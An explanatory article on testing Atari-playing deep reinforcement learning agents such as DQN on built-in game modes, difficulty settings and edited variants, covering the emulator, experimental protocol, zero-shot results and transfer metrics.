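# Testing Atari Agents on Altered Games: Game Modes, Difficulty Settings and Edited Variants

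## What an altered-game test asks

In an altered-game test, a program that has learned to play one Atari video game plays a slightly different version of it. The shields in a shooting game might start to move, or the cars in a road-crossing game might stop. These programs, called agents, learn by deep reinforcement learning. A neural network plays the game repeatedly, and a training procedure adjusts the network to favour actions that lead to a higher score. Many of these agents outscore people. The test measures how much of their skill depends on details of the version they trained on.

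### The emulator

Researchers run these agents in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600. That console came out in 1977 and had over 500 games. It is very simple by modern standards, with a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, a joystick and single button that allow 18 different actions, and 128 bytes of working memory.

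At each step, the emulator outputs a screen, the agent responds with a joystick action, and the emulator advances the game and returns a reward, normally the change in score. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game. The agent receives neither the rules nor a list of what the shapes on the screen are.

Score is a convenient but imperfect reward. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing outscored every learning agent they tried, because a player who doesn't serve never loses a point. A high score shows that the agent has found some way of getting points, which may not be the way a human would have in mind.

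Experimenters measure training in frames, the single screens that the console produces 60 times a second. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the usual budget of 200 million frames equals about 38 days of continuous play, though the emulator runs much faster than real time. Most agents choose an action and repeat it for about four frames, and Machado and colleagues recommend counting the repeated frames too. By that count, an agent that chooses an action every fourth frame makes 12.5 million choices in 50 million frames of training.

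The environment is old, but Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) still describe it in *JAXtari* as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. Part of its appeal is that professional developers made the games to entertain people, so no researcher could have shaped them to favor a particular method.

### How DQN learns to play

The early altered-game experiments mostly tested DQN (deep Q-network). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on seven games. It beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

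The network takes in the last four screens, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It uses several because a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving. For each joystick action, it outputs an estimate of the action's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

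To play, the agent takes the action with the highest number, except that some fraction of the time it takes a random action so that it keeps trying new things. Mnih and colleagues lowered that fraction from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training. The agent's rule for choosing an action based on what is on the screen is called its policy.

The harder part is getting the numbers right, since they start out random and a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Q-learning, the older method inside DQN, corrects each estimate with the help of the next one. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$, and finds itself in situation $s'$. The value of $a$ ought to equal $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action now open to it. So the method moves the old estimate part of the way towards that target:

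$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 0.5, the reward is 0, the best next value is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Then the target is 0.72 and the new estimate is 0.522. Over many repetitions, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the value of the point they set up.

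DQN uses a network because there are far too many possible screens to keep a separate value for each. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the square of the difference in the brackets. Two additions keep training stable. First, the agent stores its recent experience (the last million frames, in the 2013 version) and learns from random samples of it, because consecutive frames are so alike that learning from them in order can make training unstable. Second, later versions compute the target with a separate copy of the network that changes only occasionally.

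DQN is general in the sense that Mnih and colleagues used the same design and settings for all seven games. However, *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. This is unsurprising, since a Pong network is never trained on screens from Breakout. An altered-game test is much less demanding because it uses a changed version of the game the network was trained on.

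The agent may not manage even this, because nothing in the learning rule refers to cars, balls or aliens. The rule strengthens whatever links between screen and reward hold in training. Some of these links are part of the game as a human would understand it, while others are shortcuts, meaning cues or habits that earn reward in the training game but aren't what the game is meant to require.

### The other agents

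Four other training methods come up repeatedly in these experiments.

- **Rainbow** is DQN with six improvements that other researchers had published separately. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined them; one makes the agent replay more often the experiences it has most to learn from, and another has the network predict a whole distribution of future rewards where DQN predicts only the average.
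- **A3C**, from Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns the policy directly, as a probability for each action, alongside an estimate of how good the current situation is. Many copies of the agent play at once, and the variety of their experience does the job of DQN's stored memory.
- **PPO** also learns the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to reuse each batch of play for several updates, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move the policy far in one go.
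- **IMPALA**, from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, splits the work between many actors that play and a central learner that updates the network. The actors' copies of the policy are always slightly out of date, and a correction called V-trace compensates for the lag.

These methods differ in how they learn and how fast, but in the usual single-game setting they all train on one unchanging version of the game and are judged by their score in that same version.

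### Why random joystick errors are a different test

An older worry about Atari agents, which is easy to confuse with this one, is that an agent could ignore the screen and replay a memorised sequence of moves. This is possible in principle because the emulator is deterministic. Every game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produces the same result.

Machado and colleagues built an agent called the Brute that does roughly this. It records the histories it has played through and follows the best one found so far, with occasional random moves to look for something better. They introduced sticky actions to defeat agents of this kind. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the action it executed on the previous frame. The disturbance is mild, because if the agent holds a new action for four frames, the old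 one blocks it for all four only about once in 256 times. It still ruined the Brute's performance, as these average scores after 50 million frames show.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
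| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When Asterix and Space Invaders were deterministic, the Brute easily beat DQN, which shows how little a score can mean in such games. DQN's scores hardly changed under sticky actions, so it is responding to the screen and not relying on the crudest kind of memorisation.

Sticky actions do not rule out much else. They interfere with the joystick but leave the aliens, the shields and the rules unchanged. The agent also trains with the same randomness, so it can get used to it. An agent could react well to what is on the screen and still rely on some feature that has never varied.

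Sticky actions are good practice, and most careful experiments now use them, but they don't replace testing agents on altered games. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN with sticky actions on the ordinary version of Space Invaders, where it averaged about 699 points. The trained agent averaged about 259 in a version whose shields slide from side to side. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used the same 0.25 sticky-action setting and 200 million frames of training, and their agents also lost much of their score when the game changed.

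### The question, and two ways of asking it

The default game is the version that starts when nobody touches a switch, and agents usually train on it. Any altered version is a variant. An altered-game test checks whether a policy that scores well in the default game still works when a small part of that game changes.

Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, shows why an altered-game test is informative. Farebrother and colleagues observe that one simple policy, going up and avoiding the cars, suits every variant of the game. An agent that had learned this policy would cope with different traffic, but one that had learned when to move in a particular traffic pattern might score just as well in the default game and do badly in other variants. The usual practice of training and evaluating in the same environment cannot distinguish these two agents.

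The variant has to stay close to the original for this to work. If the experimenter changes nearly everything, failure is unsurprising and is weak evidence of what the agent learned. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of game-playing systems, accordingly treats a new map, a new mode and a whole new game as separate tests of generalisation.

The same survey separates using an agent as it is from training it further on the target task. In a zero-shot test, the experimenter freezes the network's weights and runs the agent in the variant, so the score reflects only what the agent learned in the default game. In fine-tuning, the experimenter starts from the trained weights and continues training in the variant, which measures whether the earlier training gives the network a useful start.

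An agent can fail a zero-shot test and still do well after fine-tuning. With the sliding shields in Space Invaders, Farebrother and colleagues' agents did badly zero-shot, but after fine-tuning they outscored agents trained from scratch for the same number of frames in that variant. The network had learned something useful for the variant even though its policy did not transfer. A claim that an agent "does not generalise" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which test the agent failed. Zero-shot is the stricter test, and the more relevant one for finding out what the agent had learned by the end of training.

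### Making the change

Experimenters have three ways to produce a variant:

- **Console switches.** The Atari 2600 let players select other modes and difficulty levels that the developers had built into many games, and the ALE has supported these settings since Machado and colleagues' revision.
- **Memory edits.** The experimenter overwrites bytes of the emulated console's memory while the game runs, which is how *HackAtari* (2024) changes or removes parts of a game.
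- **Reimplementation.** The experimenter uses a new program that imitates the game and exposes its state and rules to direct control, as in *Toybox* (2019) and, more recently, JAXtari.

Testing naturally starts with the switches, because they need no extra work and the experimenter did not design them. The agent first plays the chosen variant with its weights frozen. Its raw score means little on its own, so it is often compared with the score of a variant-trained agent, one that learned in the variant from scratch. The agent is then fine-tuned to see how quickly it recovers.

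If the agent did badly, the experimenter next has to find out which change was responsible. The mode and difficulty switches are often poorly suited to this because they can change several things at once. Mode 1 of Freeway, for instance, adds buses, puts more vehicles in some lanes and speeds up all the traffic. Memory edits and reimplementations let the experimenter change one feature and hold the rest fixed. Repeating the test on agents of other designs helps to show whether the weakness is peculiar to DQN, and having people play the same variants gives some idea of whether the game just got harder. It is reasonable to argue about what the agent had or had not learned only after all of these checks.

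## Choosing among the variants built into the game

For most Atari games, the first step of the test is to pick a variant that the game's designers built in decades ago. A cartridge often held a numbered series of games, and the player stepped through them with the console's select button. Separate difficulty switches changed other things, usually to the player's disadvantage. In Freeway, the default is Game One, named Lake Shore Drive, with the difficulty switches in the b position. Activision's *Freeway manual* recommends this setup for beginners.

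### Setting the switches in the ALE

When the ALE gained support for these switches, Bellemare remarked in *Introducing the ALE 0.6* that agents had all been playing the easiest levels of the 60 games. The new version added two commands, named setMode and setDifficulty in the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*.

Machado and colleagues excluded the modes that need two players. That left 48 games with more than one combination of mode and difficulty, and 414 combinations in all, counting the defaults. Asteroids has 66, and Bank Heist and Space Invaders have 32 each, which together make up almost a third of the total. The median among the 48 games is only four. Eleven games have a single alternative to the default, and another twelve, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, have none.

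The choice has grown since then. The table in Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the current documentation, has 104 games, 78 of them with more than one variant. Those add up to 758 combinations without Video Cube, whose long list of modes the table abbreviates. The user now sets both switches when creating the game in Gymnasium, a Python library of reinforcement-learning environments:

`gymnasium.make("ALE/Freeway-v5", mode=1, difficulty=0)`

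The wrong variant is easy to select. Manuals number games from one and the ALE mostly numbers modes from zero, so Game Five of Freeway is mode 4. Bellemare places the invisible aliens of Space Invaders in modes 9 to 16, which are modes 8 to 15 in the ALE. Breakout's modes go up in fours, from 0 to 44, and a few games don't start at zero (Centipede's default is mode 22). The available settings also change between ALE releases. Skiing had ten modes in Machado and colleagues' list and has one now, while Pong has gone from two difficulty settings to four. Anyone reporting a result should give the ALE version and describe in words how the variant differs from the default game.

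By default, the environment offers only the joystick actions that have an effect in the game, and the Farama Foundation warns that this reduced set can differ between variants of the same game. DQN has one output per action, so a frozen network needs exactly the same list of actions in the variant as in training. Using all 18 actions in both avoids the problem.

### Four games and their variants

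Farebrother and colleagues used 13 versions of four games, including the defaults. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) later used every variant of three of those games.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic as many times as possible in 2 minutes and 16 seconds. The first four of its eight modes (0 to 3) each have a different level of traffic, and the vehicles keep constant speeds. Modes 4 to 7 have similar amounts of traffic, but the vehicles speed up and slow down at random.

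Mode 4 is therefore the default traffic with varying speeds. In their summary of the variants, Farebrother and colleagues liken it to mode 1, which has buses and extra vehicles. But when they discuss their results, they say mode 4 has exactly the same sprites (the small images used for moving objects) as the default, which fits the manual.

The difficulty switch controls what happens when a vehicle hits the chicken. At difficulty 0 the chicken falls back one lane, and at difficulty 1 it returns to the start. In both cases the agent loses ground and time but no points.

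In Hero, the player moves through a maze of caves to rescue a trapped miner, then goes on to the next maze. Of the game's five modes, the default starts at level 1, mode 1 starts at level 5, and the other three start at later levels. Some of these later levels have more enemies, harder obstacles and rooms that the player can only partly see.

A good enough player would reach level 5 from level 1 anyway, so these modes do not alter the default game as the others do. But Farebrother and colleagues' agents got only to level 3 or 4 in training, so mode 1 put them in a maze they had never seen. Because level 5 adds very few new mechanics, it is a reasonable test of whether an agent has learned to handle mazes in general.

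**Breakout.** The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall six layers deep, and has five balls. There are three sets of rules:

- Under the standard rules, the player has to clear two walls, one after the other.
- In Timed Breakout, the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible, using as many of the five balls as it takes.
- In Breakthru, the ball carries on through the bricks instead of bouncing off them, and quickly gains speed and points.

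Each set of rules comes in four forms. One is plain, one lets the player steer the ball in flight, one lets the player catch the ball and release it at a slower speed, and one has an invisible wall that lights up briefly whenever the ball knocks out a brick. The difficulty switch narrows the paddle by a quarter.

The invisible wall poses a different challenge from a narrow paddle. Bellemare notes that it requires memory, because the player has to remember where the bricks are between flashes. DQN receives only the last four screens, so the wall disappears from its input soon after each flash.

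**Space Invaders.** The player slides a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen, shooting at a grid of descending aliens and sheltering behind three shields. Arcade History's *Space Invaders [Model CX2632]* describes four variations:

- The shields move back and forth, which makes sheltering behind them hazardous.
- The aliens' bombs zigzag.
- The bombs fall faster.
- The aliens are invisible, except for a moment after the player hits one.

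The difficulty switch adds a fifth change by widening the cannon, so that it is easier to hit.

The modes cover all 16 combinations of the four variations, so a mode is easy to misread. Farebrother and colleagues describe mode 9 only as the one with hidden aliens. But in Rusu and colleagues' scheme, mode 8 hides the aliens and changes nothing else, so mode 9 must include a second change, most likely the moving shields that are the only change in mode 1. If so, a low score in mode 9 doesn't show how an agent copes with invisible aliens alone.

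### Using every combination

The designers of these three games combined their modifications systematically, and the manuals sometimes print the grid of combinations. Rusu and colleagues treat each grid as a factorial design, an experiment that includes every combination of its factors' settings.

| Game | Factors and number of settings | Variants, with the default | Variants that change one factor |
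|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | cannon (2), shields (2), zigzag (2), bomb speed (2), visibility (2) | 32 | 5 |
| Breakout | paddle (2), rules (3), extras (4) | 24 | 6 |
| Freeway | penalty for a hit (2), traffic (4), speeds (2) | 16 | 5 |

Rusu and colleagues used all 72. The advantage of a full grid is that the experimenter can measure one factor many times against different backgrounds. In Space Invaders, for example, there are 16 pairs of variants that differ only in whether the shields move. Write $s(1,x)$ for an agent's score with moving shields and $s(0,x)$ for its score with fixed ones, where $x$ stands for the other four settings. The average effect of moving the shields is then

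$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{x}\left[\,s(1,x)-s(0,x)\,\right]$$

The grid also shows interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose zigzagging bombs alone lower an agent's score by 100 points, and fast bombs alone also lower it by 100. If the two together lower it by 350, the extra 150 is an interaction. The game's description warns that this combination will keep even experienced players busy.

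To test for such effects, Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance, a standard method for checking whether group averages differ by more than the variation within groups would explain. They found statistically significant interactions in all three games, both for agents trained in the variants and for default-trained agents tested in them without further training. Predicting the effect of a combination by adding up the losses from each change tested separately would therefore be risky.

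A full grid takes a lot of computation if each variant also needs its own agent trained on it for comparison. At 200 million steps per agent, as in Rusu and colleagues' work, one run for every version of the three games comes to 14.4 billion steps. Farebrother and colleagues chose fewer variants so that they could repeat each run. A small selection can still contain clean comparisons. Theirs, for example, includes mode 1 of Freeway and mode 1 of Space Invaders, each at two difficulty settings, so the versions in each pair differ only in difficulty setting.

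### What each change alters

It helps to work out which part of the game a variant changes before running anything. The table below separates changes to the picture, which alter how something looks but leave the information on the screen, from changes to what can be seen, which remove information the player needs. Dynamics are the rules by which one moment of the game leads to the next.

| Mainly alters | Built-in change | Also alters |
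|---|---|---|
| Picture | Breakout: Timed rules (seconds replace the score on screen) | Number of walls |
| Dynamics | Freeway: varying speeds | – |
| Dynamics | Freeway: a hit sends the chicken back to the start | – |
| Dynamics | Freeway: heavier traffic | Picture (buses, in mode 1) |
| Dynamics | Space Invaders: moving shields, zigzag bombs, fast bombs | – |
| Dynamics | Space Invaders: wider cannon | Picture |
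| Dynamics | Breakout: narrower paddle | Picture |
| Dynamics | Breakout: steering or catching the ball | What the player can do |
| Reward | Breakout: Breakthru rules | Dynamics (the ball passes through bricks) |
| Starting state | Hero: later first level | Mazes, enemies, some hidden rooms |
| What can be seen | Space Invaders: invisible aliens | – |
| What can be seen | Breakout: invisible bricks | – |

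Some of these entries are debatable. Timed Breakout gives a human player a new goal, but Rusu and colleagues say that its dynamics are identical to those of the standard game and that the screen differs in showing the time. The second wall cannot affect an agent that never clears the first. For most agents, timed Breakout is close to a purely visual change, the only one in the table.

*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between shifts, which change the observations, dynamics or rewards of a familiar environment, and expansions, which add new kinds of state or action. Its example of an expansion is a new type of enemy. On that view, steering the ball in Breakout is a harder test for an agent than using a narrower paddle, because the agent can't learn to steer the ball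 in the default game.

Farebrother and colleagues say they want agents to generalise across games with similar underlying dynamics but different observations, so the agent's job is to ignore whatever doesn't matter. This describes Timed Breakout well, but not the variants with fast bombs, because a player has to account for the bombs' speed to dodge them. Rusu and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that it is hard to claim that the variants have either identical dynamics or identical sets of states. The table supports them, since most of its rows are changes in dynamics.

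A small rule change can also have wide effects on an agent like DQN. Its value estimates include later rewards, so a change confined to a few situations can alter the correct value of every situation that might lead to them. Freeway's difficulty switch matters only after a collision, but it lowers the value of any position from which a collision is possible. The agent's estimates for the default game are therefore wrong over much of the road, though it may still play well if they rank the actions correctly.

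### Are the built-in variants a good choice?

The main argument for the switches is that the experimenter did not design the test. Someone who builds a variant has to decide what to change and by how much, and may unintentionally choose a change that a favoured method handles well, or one that is bound to break the agent. The cartridge designers had no method to favour. Farebrother and colleagues call the modes free from experimenter's bias, which is partly why they prefer them to an adjustable version of the game Amidar made by other researchers.

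This is a good argument about the design of the variants, but researchers still have to pick which ones to use. Farebrother and colleagues tested nine of the 366 altered versions then available. Rusu and colleagues left themselves less choice by using every variant of the three best-selling of those four games, although they took the list of four from earlier work.

The designers mostly meant the variants to make the game harder. Bellemare says the difficulty switches do this in almost all games, and the Space Invaders variations were meant to challenge experienced players. An agent that scores lower in such a variant may have learned something too narrow, or it may just be playing a harder game. The Breakout variant that lets the player catch the ball looks like an exception, since it gives the player more control, but exceptions are scarce. The switches are therefore a poor source of simplifications,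 which are variants that should be no harder for a person.

How hard a variant is for people is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is for an agent. When Rusu and colleagues trained agents from scratch, invisible bricks barely changed the final score, but invisible aliens changed it a lot. Freeway's harsher penalty had no significant effect on learning. An experimenter can't judge a variant's difficulty from the manual and needs an agent trained on that variant to measure it.

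The small number of variants is another limitation. Farebrother and colleagues point out that other tests of generalisation often use programs that generate many more versions of an environment. The median game has four versions, so there is rarely enough variety to train on some and hold back the rest, and an average over three variants is weak evidence of how the agent would do in a fourth. But the limits of the hardware kept the variants close to the original game, as this kind of test requires.

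The most serious drawback is that many variants change several things at once. Of the 69 altered versions in the three factorial designs, only 16 change a single factor. Even some of those combine several changes, such as Freeway's mode 1, which Rusu and colleagues count as a single change of traffic in their design. Freeway's mode 4 and Space Invaders' mode 1 are better starting points, because each keeps the default's sprites and changes only how some of them move.

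## Running the test without further training

Once the experimenter has picked a variant, the trained agent plays it without further learning. Farebrother and colleagues tested DQN this way in a paper first presented at a workshop in 2018 and last revised in 2020. They tested only one algorithm, but Blüml and colleagues have since found that newer agents also fail on altered games, even simplified ones. The protocol is easy to copy, and knowing its weak points helps when reading later experiments.

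### The protocol

For each game, Farebrother and colleagues took these steps:

1. They trained DQN on the default game for 50 million frames.
2. They froze the network's weights.
3. They ran the frozen agent for 100 episodes in each variant and averaged its scores.
4. They did this for five separate training runs and averaged the five results.
5. For comparison, they trained new DQN agents from scratch in each variant, also for 50 million frames.

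In Freeway, 50 million frames is about 6,100 games.

The other details follow the evaluation rules of Machado and colleagues. The joystick is sticky, and the agent can use all 18 actions but gets no signal when it loses a life. It also continues to take occasional random actions during the test, 1% of the time in their settings. They note that Atari agents tend to score better with a little randomness than with none.

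Averaging over 100 episodes gives a good estimate of how well one agent plays, but two training runs of the same method can produce quite different agents. Repeating the training shows how much the result depends on luck. For a claim about DQN in general, the sample size is therefore the five training runs, not the 500 episodes. Five is small, though the results that made DQN famous came from only one run per game.

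The score of the agents trained from scratch shows only the level DQN reaches in a variant after 50 million frames, using settings that nobody tuned for that variant. Farebrother and colleagues describe this score as a theoretical upper bound on what DQN can achieve in the variant, but the agents had probably not finished learning. In the default Space Invaders, Machado and colleagues' DQN averaged 687 points after 50 million frames and 824 after 200 million.

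### The nine results

The table gives the average of the five runs, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses. The share retained is the zero-shot score divided by the score of the variant-trained agents. The last column gives the score for repeating one joystick action for the whole game.

| Variant | Change | Zero-shot | Variant-trained | Share retained | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
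| Freeway m1d0 | Heavier, faster traffic with buses | 0.2 (0.2) | 4.8 (9.3) | 4% | 5.0 |
| Freeway m1d1 | The same, and a hit sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) | – | 4.2 |
| Freeway m4d0 | Default traffic at varying speeds | 15.8 (1.0) | 29.9 (0.7) | 53% | 7.5 |
| Hero m1d0 | Starts at level 5 | 82.1 (89.3) | 1,425.2 (1,755.1) | 6% | 75.8 |
| Hero m2d0 | Starts at a later level | 33.9 (38.7) | 326.1 (130.4) | 10% | 12.0 |
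| Breakout m12d0 | Invisible wall | 43.4 (11.1) | 67.6 (32.4) | 64% | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | Moving shields | 258.9 (88.3) | 753.6 (31.6) | 34% | 192.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | Moving shields, wider cannon | 140.4 (61.4) | 698.5 (31.3) | 20% | 180.9 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | Invisible aliens, probably with moving shields | 179.0 (75.1) | 518.0 (16.7) | 35% | 174.6 |

The clearest evidence of narrow learning comes from variants that are no harder for DQN than the default game, and moving shields are the best example. Agents trained with moving shields scored 754 on average, slightly more than the 699 that DQN scored in the default game, where the shields are fixed. But agents trained with fixed shields lost almost two-thirds of their score when tested with moving ones.

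Freeway m4d0 differs from the default game only in the vehicles' speeds. Agents trained in this mode made 29.9 crossings, slightly fewer than the 31 or 32 that DQN makes in the default game. Agents transferred from the default game without further training made about half as many. They could evidently still cross the road, but whatever they had learned about timing worked much less well at the new speeds.

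In Space Invaders with moving shields, the wider cannon lowered the variant-trained agents' scores by about 7% and the transferred agents' scores by about 46%. A person would only need to dodge a little more carefully. The exact size of this effect is uncertain with only five runs, but it fits the warning that changes can do more damage in combination than separately.

Performance dropped least in Breakout, probably because a player can do well by keeping the paddle under the ball, which stays visible. It would have dropped more for an agent that relied on seeing the bricks.

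The spread between runs makes some of the other comparisons less certain. In Breakout, the gap between the transferred and variant-trained agents is about 1.6 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such a gap), so it could be luck. The drop from 1,425 to 82 in Hero m1d0 could also be luck, since it is only about 1.7 standard errors. The standard deviation of the variant-trained scores there is larger than their average, so one or two runs must have done far better than the rest. The evidence of a real loss is stronger in Hero m2d0, where the gap is nearly five standard errors, and stronger still in Freeway m4d0 and all three Space Invaders variants.

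### What one repeated action scores

Farebrother and colleagues label the last column "best action". This presumably refers to a baseline from Bellemare and colleagues, who had an agent repeat one action throughout each episode and reported the score of the action that did best. Such an agent ignores the screen, so any agent with useful skill ought to beat its score.

In Freeway, the best action is presumably to push up all the time. This scores about 23 crossings in the default game, which is most of what a trained DQN gets. In m1d0 it scores 5.0, while the transferred agents averaged 0.2.

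Compared with the floor, a score of 0.2 suggests that the agent's responses to the new traffic are hurting its performance, not just failing to help. It may wait for gaps that never come, or back away from vehicles that pose no threat. The score can't show which, but watching a few games might.

The variant-trained agents are also a flawed standard of comparison. They averaged 4.8 in m1d0, no better than pushing up. The standard deviation was 9.3, so one of the five runs must have made more than 20 crossings and the other four almost none. In m1d1, none of the five runs learned to cross.

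This is likely because Freeway gives no reward until the chicken has crossed every lane. An untrained agent moves mostly at random, and Bellemare and colleagues found that a random player scores close to zero even in the default game. Heavier traffic makes a lucky first crossing even less likely. The 4% in the table is therefore a comparison between two failures and gives little evidence about transfer.

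In Space Invaders, the transferred agents kept between 20% and 35% of the variant-trained score, but a player that repeats one action can score about as well or better. It earns 181 points in m1d1, where the transferred agents averaged 140, and 175 in m9d0, where they averaged 179. In the variant with only moving shields, the transferred agents scored somewhat higher than this player, but five runs can't establish a difference that small. They clearly beat it in only two of the nine variants, Freeway m4d0 and Breakout m12d0.

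Other simple players sometimes outscore one that repeats a single action. In Bellemare and colleagues' tests on the default games, the best fixed action scored 0 in Hero, while random play scored 712. In Seaquest, the best fixed action scored 160, but mixing in 5% random actions raised the best score to 451. They ran 37 simple players: one random, 18 that each repeated a single action, and 18 that did so with occasional random actions. None of these requires training, so it takes little compute to run all 37 in every variant and use the highest score as the floor.

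### Testing the agent as it trains

A test at the end of training cannot show whether the agent ever had a policy that worked in the variant. Farebrother and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the network every 500,000 frames, giving 100 copies per training run, and ran each copy for 100 episodes in the variants, again averaging over five runs. A hundred games of Freeway take about 816,000 frames, so testing a copy on Freeway takes more frames than the training between one copy and the next.

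In Freeway m4d0, the score rose and then levelled off. In m1d0 and m1d1, it rose at first but later fell, even as the agent continued training on the default game. Farebrother and colleagues call this overfitting, a term from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and is tested on others it has not seen. Early in training, the model learns patterns that hold in both sets, so both scores improve. Later it starts to fit peculiarities of the training examples, so its training score keeps rising while its test score falls. In their experiment, the default game corresponds to the training examples and the variants correspond to the test examples.

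The analogy is reasonable but not exact, because test examples in supervised learning normally come from the same source as the training examples, whereas a variant has different rules or traffic. An agent that replaces a general habit with one that works better in the default game is doing what its training rewards. Still, the curves show that more training on one version can make an agent worse at another, and a single test at the end would not reveal this.

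Before attributing such a fall to overfitting, the experimenter should check whether the agent has also got worse at the default game. DQN's learning is often unstable. In Machado and colleagues' runs, its average score in default Breakout dropped from 75 points after 50 million frames to 35 after 200 million. This problem did not arise in Freeway, where their DQN improved from 13.8 crossings after 10 million frames to 31.7 after 50 million and did not fall back at the later milestones.

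The single-action scores suggest a possible explanation for the rise and fall. An agent might first learn to move up, which earns a few crossings in any traffic, and only later learn when to pause for the default traffic. The pauses would earn it more crossings in the default game but fewer in m1d0. If so, the curve for m1d0 should peak at around 5 crossings, and the agent should move up less often as training goes on. Both predictions would be easy to check with saved networks.

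The other games did not show a clear rise and fall. Farebrother and colleagues attribute this to the much more complex dynamics and gameplay of those games' variants. Another possibility is that the scores never rose far enough to fall much. In Hero and most of the Space Invaders variants, the final scores were close to what an agent earns by repeating one action. In Breakout, following the ball is useful whether or not the bricks are visible, so further training need not lower the score.

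If an experimenter picks the checkpoint that did best in the variant and reports its score, the result is not strictly zero-shot, because the variant was used to choose the agent. The score will also be too high on average, since the best of 100 noisy measurements is partly due to luck. Machado and colleagues make the same point about reporting the best score from training. Testing the chosen network again on fresh episodes corrects this bias. Farebrother and colleagues instead went on to try dropout and weight penalties, two standard ways of reducing overfitting.

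### Did the Hero agent memorise its route?

The default-trained agents scored very low in Hero's mode 1. Farebrother and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents memorised trajectories instead of learning how to get through mazes in general.

DQN is almost certainly not replaying a fixed list of joystick moves. It keeps no count of its moves, and sticky actions would throw such a list out of step, as they did for the Brute. Machado and colleagues' DQN still averaged 11,564 points in Hero after 50 million frames with sticky actions, and Hero was not among the three games where they saw lower scores than in earlier published work.

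A weaker kind of memorisation is much more plausible. The mazes are the same in every game, so the agent could learn what to do in each room, such as where to go left or drop down. This policy can recover from joystick errors because it reacts to the room on the screen, but it would be useless in rooms it had never seen, such as those in mode 1.

The poor result in mode 1 fits this account but doesn't prove it. An agent with some general skill at mazes might also fail at level 5 if one unfamiliar obstacle killed it early. Level 5 is also a hard place for DQN to start, as the uneven scores of the variant-trained agents show.

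Two further tests would help separate these explanations. The first is to start the agent partway through a maze it already knows, at a point it rarely visits. Bellemare and colleagues' emulator can save and restore the state of a game, so the experimenter could save such positions while a person plays. An agent that had memorised a route would often get lost, while one that could find its way through mazes should cope.

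The second test is to train the agent for longer on the default game. Machado and colleagues' DQN reached 18,843 points in Hero after 200 million frames, so an agent trained for longer may reach level 5. If it then did well in mode 1 but failed in a mode that starts past the levels it had reached, that would be good evidence that it learns Hero one maze at a time.

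## Measuring how much of the skill carries over

In Freeway m4d0, where vehicles change speed at random, Farebrother and colleagues' agents trained on the default game averaged 15.8 crossings. Depending on what this score is compared with, the agents lost either more than half of their skill or almost none.

### Scoring a single transfer

Let $T$ be the transferred agent's score in the variant, $D$ its score in the default game, $V$ the score of agents trained in the variant, and $F$ a floor, such as the score from repeating one action. In m4d0, $T = 15.8$, $D = 31.4$, $V = 29.9$ and $F = 7.5$.

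| Measure | Formula | Freeway m4d0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the default score | $T/D$ | 50% |
| Share of the variant-trained score | $T/V$ | 53% |
| Share of the variant-trained score above the floor | $(T-F)/(V-F)$ | 37% |

The share of the default score is the easiest measure to calculate because it needs no new agents. But it can mislead, because points may be easier or harder to get in the variant. If a variant doubled every reward, an agent could collect half as many rewards and still get the same score.

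Dividing by the score of agents trained on the variant deals with this problem, since those agents play under the same rules. But the ratio is only as reliable as those agents' scores, and it also counts points that need no skill. For example, an agent that only pushed up would get 25% in m4d0.

Subtracting the floor removes that credit, but it can go badly wrong when the variant-trained agents are no better than the floor. In Freeway m1d0, the transferred agents scored 0.2, the variant-trained agents 4.8 and the best single action 5.0. The formula then gives

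$$\frac{0.2-5.0}{4.8-5.0} = 24$$

or 2,400%, for an agent that almost never crosses the road. Nobody would take this figure seriously, but the same formula gives 98% in m1d1, which looks like nearly perfect transfer. There, both groups of agents failed to cross. The measure is only safe when the variant-trained agents clearly beat the floor.

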